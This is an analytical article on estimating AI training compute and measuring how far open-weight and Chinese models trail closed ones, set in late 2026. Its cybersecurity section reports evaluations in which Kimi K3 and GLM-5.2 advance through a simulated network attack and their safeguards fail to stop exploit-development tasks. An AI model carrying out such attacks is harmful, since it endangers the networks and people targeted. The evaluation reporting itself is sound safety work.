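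American export controls are a major reason for the gap. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, although the rules have changed several times. Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, including the H20, which counts as about 0.15 of an H100. But the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed often limits how quickly a model can generate answers. A developer with 100,000 H20s counts as having 15,000 H100-equivalents, but can serve many more users than one with 15,000 H100s.

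Smuggled chips make an individual Chinese developer's computing capacity harder to estimate, because sales records may list a buyer in another country. They matter less for the national limit, since the world total already includes every chip Nvidia sells. The effect on a single company's estimate could be large, as 100,000 smuggled H100s would provide about as much capacity as MiniMax and Z.ai had together.

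Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* includes chips from China's Huawei in the world total, but it relies on outside estimates of their number, and it is unclear whether those estimates cover chips sold or chips running. A Huawei chip may also do less useful work than its rated speed implies if a developer's software was written for Nvidia chips.

Renting chips abroad is the easiest way for Chinese developers to exceed the national limit. A company in Beijing can use Nvidia chips in a Southeast Asian data centre without bringing them into China, and a count based on ownership assigns those chips to the company that owns them. OpenAI would appear to have almost no compute if counted the same way, so a low Chinese share of the world's chips doesn't prove that every Chinese developer is short of them.

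## Estimating the compute in a training run

A developer's stock of chips limits what it can train, but training its flagship model may use only a small part of it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Leading developers have probably exceeded that since, but they don't publish the figures needed to check.

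### Parameters and tokens

The first method covers pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. It estimates the compute from the size of the model and the amount of text:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens

Predicting a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

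Many models are now "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a small part of the network, so only the parameters active for each token count towards the estimate. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), states that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active per token, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens of text. Pretraining therefore took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion). Using the total parameter count would give an answer 33 times too high.

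The same calculation works for any developer that publishes both numbers. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 55 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, which gives 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The newer Kimi K3 has 104.2 billion active parameters, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the training run took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

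The formula leaves out some of the computation in pretraining, such as comparing each token with the ones before it, which takes a lot of compute in long texts. Developers may also add a "mid-training" stage. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, was trained on 5.03 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 0.6 trillion more in mid-training, so counting only pretraining would miss about a tenth of the tokens.

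Post-training is a much larger omission from the 9.7 × 10²⁴ figure. It now relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. DeepSeek trained separate expert versions of V4 for mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions, put each through reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

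Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much the formula can miss. Moonshot didn't repeat K3's pretraining or add parameters, so the formula gives both models the same compute. But the company spent far more on post-training, and the model gained about 11 points on the Artificial Analysis index, according to 虎嗅's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), a Chinese report on the release.

### Chips and time

The second method starts from the hardware:

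FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 H100s for 100 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the developer achieves 40% of that. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run takes about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Leaked figures for GPT-4 allow a check on a real model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days, and that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100. That is equivalent to about 8,300 H100s running for 95 days, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would mean the chips ran at about 31% of peak.

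Peak speed is easy to get wrong because chips work faster with less precise numbers. H100-equivalents are based on the H100's 8-bit speed, but the example above uses its 16-bit speed, which is half that. Using the 8-bit speed in the example would double the estimate.

The share of peak is harder to estimate, especially for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating answers and more of each chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% of peak for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At 10%, 100 days on 100,000 H100s would yield only 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the first estimate for the same rental bill.

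The second method can cover reinforcement learning, but only if the developer says how long that stage lasted and how efficiently it ran. It can also overestimate the compute if the reported time includes failed runs and restarts.

Grok 4 illustrates the remaining uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours, about the same as 100,000 chips running for 100 days, and cost $490 million. If the chips averaged 40% of their 16-bit peak, that gives 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI lists, they would have needed to average about 56%, which would be unusually efficient, or do some of the work at 8-bit precision. Both FLOP figures depend on vague statements by xAI, as the company was then called.

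### Known runs and missing ones

When a developer publishes neither set of numbers, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the new model's scores. In tests, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

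The table lists the largest estimate for each developer. All the figures are Epoch AI's except the one for DeepSeek, which comes from the calculation above.

| Developer | Model | FLOP | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Company statements |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens, before training had finished |
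| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores and hardware |
| Z.ai | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Parameters and tokens, pretraining only |

The table is a poor guide to who trains the largest models today. Google's entry dates from 2023, and Epoch AI has no figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro or OpenAI's o3 because the benchmark method doesn't work for models trained to reason at length. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon, Muse Wonder and Grok 4.7 have no reliable public estimate either. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Its 14 months at the top probably reflect secrecy about newer models more than their size.

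Even the order in the table is uncertain. Epoch AI expects the "confident" estimates in its database to be right within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within 10 and "speculative" ones within 30. The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and the one for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" over GPT-4, which would mean about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses a rough figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining, which would also buy about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at Grok 4's cost per operation.

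### Fivefold growth a year

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. It puts the total increase among the five largest models at any time at around 10,000-fold.

Part of that growth comes from longer runs. Training time has been growing by about 1.4 times a year, so more and better chips must account for the remaining factor of about 3.6. Lengthening runs eventually stops helping, because a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, growth would slow to about 3.6 times a year unless developers added chips faster.

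The growth rate of five times a year describes the largest training runs, but the best models have often come from smaller ones. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Growth at the full rate would have meant more than 50 times as much.

### Experiments, final runs and customers

Less than half of a developer's research compute goes into the models it releases. The developer uses the rest to test ideas at small scale, generate training data, and train models it never releases. Epoch AI found that this other work took most of OpenAI's total compute in 2024, even counting the compute used for inference. By 2025, serving users took about half of the total.

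Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the compute used to train each company's released models, converted it to dollars, and divided by the company's spending on research compute. Because the spending comes before the release, they counted it over a period that began and ended one quarter earlier than the period for releases.

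| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 – September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 – June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends largely on its Hailuo video models. Their training costs are very uncertain, and the estimate for Hailuo 02 alone ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding these costs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the research total still includes work on the Hailuo models.

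These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of operations is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often. If final runs use chips twice as efficiently as other research, 10% of the spending pays for about 18% of the operations.

The distinction matters whenever a developer seems to have trained a strong model very cheaply. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have taken about 11 million chip-hours and cost $22 million if it ran on H800s at a quarter of their peak speed and $2 per chip-hour. Across the full range of prices and efficiencies that Denain and Wu use for pretraining, the cost would be $12 million to $54 million. If DeepSeek's final runs take the same share of research compute as MiniMax's or Z.ai's, it would have spent roughly $75 million to $160 million on other research compute in addition to $22 million on final training.

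OpenAI's proportions also indicate roughly how large its recent runs could be. If half its fleet does research and 9.6% of that half goes to final training, the company devotes about 5% of its chips to final runs. At the end of 2025, that was about 84,000 H100-equivalents. If each ran for a year at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations per second, together they would perform about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Grok 4's total. This assumes the 2024 proportions still hold, and OpenAI may have split the compute among several models.

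A single run of that size was much harder to justify a year earlier. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, which "would be pretty irresponsible". The analyst didn't expect a new run of that size until 2027. By the end of 2025, however, 200,000 H100s would have been less than an eighth of OpenAI's capacity.

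### Does the biggest run make the best model?

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a very large model that disappointed many people. You believes that OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. But it performed roughly as well as expected for its size. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow measured how benchmark scores rose with compute across Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which came out within eight months of each other and so used similar methods. GPT-4.5 was on that trend or slightly above it.

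OpenAI could improve its models more cheaply with new reasoning methods, which are applied in post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let developers cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still beat it at tasks such as coding and search.

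Grok 4 had a large pretraining run and a lot of reinforcement learning. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Yet testers didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which both probably took less compute to train. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

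Size hasn't put SpaceXAI ahead since then, either. In November 2026 Elon Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Musk expects Grok 5 to do better, but the company had planned to release it in the first quarter and still hadn't by early December. SpaceXAI has been training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. Those totals aren't enough to estimate the compute, because the first method requires the number of active parameters and training tokens.

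Models trained with relatively little compute provide the best evidence that methods matter. V4-Pro's pretraining took less than half the compute of GPT-4, a model about three years older, yet V4-Pro outscored even GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. Nvidia calls Nemotron 3 Ultra its "most capable model yet", although the model's pretraining took about a third as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for the older Nemotron-4 340B. Reinforcement learning accounts for some of these gains, and distillation may also have helped.

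Pretraining has also become more efficient. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares models before post-training and finds the new model on par with V4-Pro, although it activates at most 16 billion parameters per token instead of 49 billion. Trained on the same number of tokens, it would need no more than a third of the compute. DeepSeek credits better training data for part of the improvement. DeepSeek ran the comparison on its own models, so it knew what each had been trained on, but no outsider has the same control over the tests.

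Epoch AI estimates that, across the field, better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given result by about three each year, with a range of two to six. At the central rate, matching the result of V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP with methods from three years earlier would take about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer with five times as much training compute as a rival would lose its advantage if its methods were about a year and a half behind. That lag would be 11 months at the sixfold rate and 28 months at the twofold rate.

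Algorithms and scale aren't independent, though, because developers use most of their research compute to look for better algorithms. A developer with more chips can test more ideas, and at larger scale, so it should improve its methods faster. Rivals can then copy what works without repeating the failed experiments. If such copying were easy, companies behind the frontier would spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

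Copying also makes training compute harder to define. Suppose a developer uses a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to write training data for a smaller one that takes 2 × 10²⁵. The smaller model's total is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the larger model's training is excluded and 2.2 × 10²⁶ if it is included. Epoch AI raises this problem but doesn't propose a rule, so a comparison between two developers should at least use the same method for both.

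### What a compute lead predicts

When a developer keeps its methods the same, a larger training run should produce a better model, as it did with Llama 3. Between developers, computing capacity is a better guide to the general level of their models than to their exact order. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had the most capacity of the five large American developers. A year later, they have the three best public models, ahead of Meta and SpaceXAI, but Anthropic, which was third in capacity, has the best model. With only five developers, the same three would rank highest by chance one time in ten.

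The size of a data centre is even weaker evidence about a particular model. SpaceXAI owns the largest known data centre, but Anthropic and other companies also use it, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The broad match between developers' computing capacity and the quality of their models doesn't show that the capacity came first, since a developer with a good model can use the revenue to rent more chips.

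## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Better methods help developers with fewer chips stay close to the leaders, and many of those developers publish their models' weights. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed model had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. Other estimates of the gap for 2026 range from about one to ten months because they use different tests and definitions of the gap.

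### Four ways to express the gap

- The gap in points is the difference between two models' scores on the same index.
- The lag at release is the time between the day a closed model first reached a score and the day an open-weight model matched it.
- The current lag is the time since a closed model first reached the score of today's best open-weight model.
- The catch-up time is how long open-weight models take to match a particular closed model. For today's leader, it can only be a forecast.

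*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the two lags with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with a score of 368.

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | Ergo (Amazon, United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 337 | 323 |
| Points behind Fable 5.2 | 31 | 45 |
| First closed model at that level | Claude Fable 5.1, September 1 | Claude Fable 5, June 9 |
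| Weights released | November 4 | December 1 |
| Lag at release | 64 days | 175 days |
| Lag on December 3 | 93 days | 177 days |

Kimi's lag grew by 29 days after its release only because 29 days passed. If no better open-weight model appears by January 3, the lag will be 124 days. If one appears that day and matches Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9, the lag will drop to 55 days. The lag is therefore lowest at release and grows until a better open-weight model appears, so quoting the release figure a month later understates the gap.

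Catch-up times are usually longer. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, so open-weight models took at most 148 days to overtake that model (June 9 to November 4). If they take as long with Fable 5.2, they will match it in early April 2027. Forecasts from trend lines can go badly wrong. Dborin's blog post *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* made its forecast in the title, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

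### Chinese models and open-weight models

"Open-weight" and "Chinese" describe different sets of models, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google have all released open-weight models, while Alibaba offers some of its stronger models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through an API. The leading open-weight developers haven't always been Chinese, either. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) includes a timeline of important open-weight releases. Meta and the French company Mistral made six of the first seven, up to July 2024, and Chinese developers made all four from February to August 2026.

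The measured gap can vary considerably depending on whether the comparison uses the best Chinese model or the best open-weight model. When Artificial Analysis published version 5 of its index on October 27, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, 12 points behind the leader. Moonshot hadn't released its weights yet, and the best models with released weights scored 32, which put them 26 points behind. Eight days later, Moonshot released the weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro became the best open-weight model as well.

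### One model, three indices

Moonshot announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, on July 16 and released its weights on July 27. Measured from the announcement date, it trailed closed models by between five weeks and five months.

| Index | Lag on July 16 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 37–49 days |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 84 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (estimate) | 133–161 days |

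*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives ranges because Kimi K3 scored between two closed models. On the Intelligence Index, it scored above Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and below Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. Raschka's method always counts from the release of the higher-scoring closed model, so it gives the shorter lag. Raschka also dates the open model by the release of its weights, which makes the Progress Index figure 95 days instead of 84.

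By scaling01's calculation, the Intelligence Index then gave 58% of its weight to agent work and short coding tasks, and Kimi K3 was good at both. Kimi K3 did worse on FrontierMath, where it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. In the results Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested long documents or cybersecurity.

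A small error in a model's score can produce a large error in its estimated lag. Kimi K3's estimated score on the Epoch index was 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The bottom of that interval is about the level of Epoch AI's score for GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the top is at the level of its score for GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The lag could therefore have been anywhere from about three to seven months.

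### Averages, thresholds and nearest matches

Epoch AI averages the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, so that the result doesn't depend on a single release. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. The average lag is four months, but the test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in 5% of repeated estimates. If its central score has to be higher than the leading model's, the average lag is six months.

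The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier found average gaps of three months and 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap had widened slightly.

Another approach sets several score thresholds on each benchmark, such as 60%, and measures the time between the first closed model to pass each one and the first open-weight model to do so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each. Applied to 17 benchmarks in 2026, this method gave a lag of about four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

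Open-weight models probably score too well on public tests, because developers can train them on the questions or on very similar tasks. The gap measured on private tests may be somewhat too large, however. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts, whose software may make the models perform worse. Some developers of closed models may also have seen questions from tests considered private.

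The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compares countries instead. It put the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put that later model about six months behind.

| Source | Comparison | Tests | Definition of lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Open-weight and closed | Progress Index | From the first closed model at or above the score | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 |
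| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed | Epoch Capabilities Index | Daily average, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| 17-benchmark comparison | Open-weight and closed | 9 public, 8 private | Time between first models to pass each threshold | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese and American | 7 public, 2 non-public | Position relative to the American trend | About 8 months |
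| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Chinese and American | 8 public, 1 non-public | Nearest American model | About 6 months |

### CAISI's eight months

CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most disputed of these because DeepSeek's own results are much better. By CAISI's reading, the benchmarks DeepSeek chose put V4 Pro level with models about two months old. DeepSeek was more modest in its technical paper, which concedes a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag at release was only 2.2 months, according to the website *How far behind is open-source AI?*

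CAISI's method resembles the Epoch index, with results scaled so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

The main weakness of CAISI's comparison is its choice of tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 or came within a point of it on all five science and mathematics tests. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on three others, covering cybersecurity, abstract puzzles and translating code between programming languages. Because CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, those three tests carry about half the weight in V4 Pro's result. A measure weighted mostly toward science and mathematics would show a much shorter lag, although the mathematics tests are nearly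 saturated.

CAISI responds that it committed to the tests before it saw the results. This rules out choosing tests based on the results to make DeepSeek look bad, but the original choice could still favour American models. Outsiders also can't check the program-translation test, PortBench, because CAISI keeps it secret.

A tester can also make an open-weight model look worse by running it incorrectly. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. This checks the basic setup, but not the setup for the long agent tasks where V4 Pro did badly. In CAISI's later work on GLM-5.2, the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt supplied by Z.ai. The V4 Pro cybersecurity score is also less certain than the others, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

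CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in American leadership, but the 17-benchmark comparison supports its estimate, having also found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests. Eight months is a reasonable estimate of V4 Pro's lag on hard tasks its developer hadn't prepared for, but it is too long for the familiar science and mathematics tests.

GLM-5.2's shorter lag doesn't show that China was catching up, either. CAISI's results for that model omit ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points. GLM-5.2 was still far behind on PortBench, scoring 42% to GPT-5.5's 78%. It also did significantly worse there than the older Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had described its coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

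### What a new set of tests did to the gap

The gap between open-weight and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index has changed in 2026, partly because the index changed. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, April 2026) lists scores of 60 for GPT-5.5 and 52 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. By June, Artificial Analysis scored them at 55 and 44 on a new version of the index, which widened the gap from 8 points to 11.

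Kimi K3 then brought open-weight developers much closer to the top. In July it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, three points behind Fable 5. The gap was still three points on version 4.3 of the index, but it was 12 points on version 5, which has more private tests and harder agent tasks.

Private questions explain only part of that increase. Two tests in version 5 account for more than half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 12-point deficit, and neither is private:

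| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Weight | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 37% | 68% | 10% | 3.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 34% | 59% | 15% | 3.8 points |

Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, so developers had less reason to prepare for it. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model, open or closed, on the more familiar Terminal-Bench 4.0. This suggests that open-weight models do worst on unfamiliar or especially difficult work, whether or not the questions are secret.

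The 12-point figure is also out of date. Fable 5.2 has since scored 65, so the gap is 19 points if Kimi K3.1 Pro still scores 46. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (December 4, 2026) still gives a gap of 11 to 12 points, which is consistent with the scores of the closed models that led in October.

### Cybersecurity

The lag matters most where a model could do serious harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only ten weeks later.

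The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber capabilities before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
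|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 steps | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Complete attacks on that network | – | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two public models |
| Tasks on which the model reached the most serious level of software exploitation | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Although Kimi K3 completed only one attack in ten, UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it.

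Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The American models ran with some of their safeguards switched off, so the scores measure the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get them to do. CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten agent tasks that involved developing exploits. Stronger safeguards would be of limited help because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove them.

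The results are consistent with Amodei's estimate but can't confirm it. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 had roughly the same overall cyber ability as Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, a shorter lag than Amodei estimated. But Amodei was talking about the most dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic had restricted access to its strongest model, Mythos Preview. That model scored 57% on CAISI's run of the exploit test, and Kimi K3 later scored 32%. More than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no open-weight model had matched it, so the lag behind that model was still growing.

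### How followers catch up

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which a leading developer finds a new method and moves ahead, then rivals work out what it did and copy it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other open-weight developers also publish technical reports, which help their rivals learn from them.

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods and conclude that open-weight models have caught up twice as fast in each new period. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which opened the current period of AI agents. The pattern depends on which model marks the start of each period. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests. Open-weight models took six months to match it, which would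 reduce the catch-up time since o1-preview by less than a third.

Distillation is another way to catch up. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, saves its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In the strict form, the weaker model is also trained to match the probabilities the stronger one assigned to each possible next token, which requires more access than customers normally get. Some people also call it distillation when the stronger model grades the weaker one's answers.

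Developers routinely distil their own models, as DeepSeek did when it trained V4 to imitate several specialised versions. The dispute is about copying a rival's model without permission. According to scaling01, Anthropic has repeatedly said it traced such copying to Chinese developers. Scaling01 accepts that the copying happens but says outsiders don't know how much it helped.

Since about autumn 2025, Chinese developers' scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American developers' scores, even after correcting for gains being harder near the top of the scale. Distillation could explain this, but so could copying published methods or training for well-known tests. Distillation alone is unlikely to explain Kimi K3.1 Pro's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it had no better model to imitate.

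### What may keep them behind

If closed developers hold back their best models for longer, distillation becomes harder because followers can't copy outputs they haven't seen, but the measured lag gets shorter because it counts only public models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of about 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. Scaling01 suggests that Chinese developers' lighter safety testing could hide about a month of the true lag. Adding that month to Raschka's 93 days would give a lag of about four months.

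Limited compute is a more lasting handicap. A follower runs fewer failed experiments but still has to train its own model and run it for customers. Models with equal scores can also need different amounts of compute. Scaling01 argues that Kimi K3 has more parameters than Opus 4.8 and reasons less efficiently, so Moonshot may need more compute to give equally good answers. However, parameter counts for closed models are mostly guesses, and Kimi K3.1 Pro improved greatly on K3 without new pretraining.

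Open-weight developers may also lack data on how people use their models. Anthropic and OpenAI learn what to improve from the successes and complaints of their many business customers, whose agents do long, varied tasks. When other companies host an open-weight model, its developer loses much of that information along with the sales. This could help explain why Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their own tests. They give other reasons too, including Anthropic's better software for using the model.

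Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, argues in the newsletter Interconnects that open models are always catching up because the best closed ones keep making new kinds of valuable work possible. Trend lines don't settle whether he is right. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the Epoch index.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag with METR's time horizons. It finds that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind, but their horizon doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. For now, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. When the best closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, an open-weight one can manage tasks of about seven hours, which is enough for much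 of the work businesses want done.

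## Measuring who uses open-weight models and what their release does to rivals

By most counts, people download and adapt Chinese open-weight models more than any others. Yet about 95% of American businesses' spending on model access goes to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly for closed models. Both can be true because open-weight models are cheap, and because downloads, adapted models, tokens and bills measure different kinds of use.

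### What a download counts

Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their weights, counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. A company that runs automated software tests may download the same small model hundreds of times a day, while a bank that copies a model to its own servers and runs it for a year adds one download. Cloud companies also keep copies, so thousands of their customers can use a model without adding to the count.

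*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models on the site and assigns each to the country where its developer is headquartered. Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in summer 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. The count leaves out other sites such as China's ModelScope, so it probably understates Chinese use. Lambert and Brand argue that other usage data show the same trend. This is good evidence of a shift toward Chinese models, but the size of their lead is much less certain.

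Many downloads have nothing to do with chatbots. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and fairly old model that helps software search text, had about 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. That is more than twice as many as all of Google's and Meta's models combined. Lambert and Brand exclude such models, but Hugging Face's totals include them.

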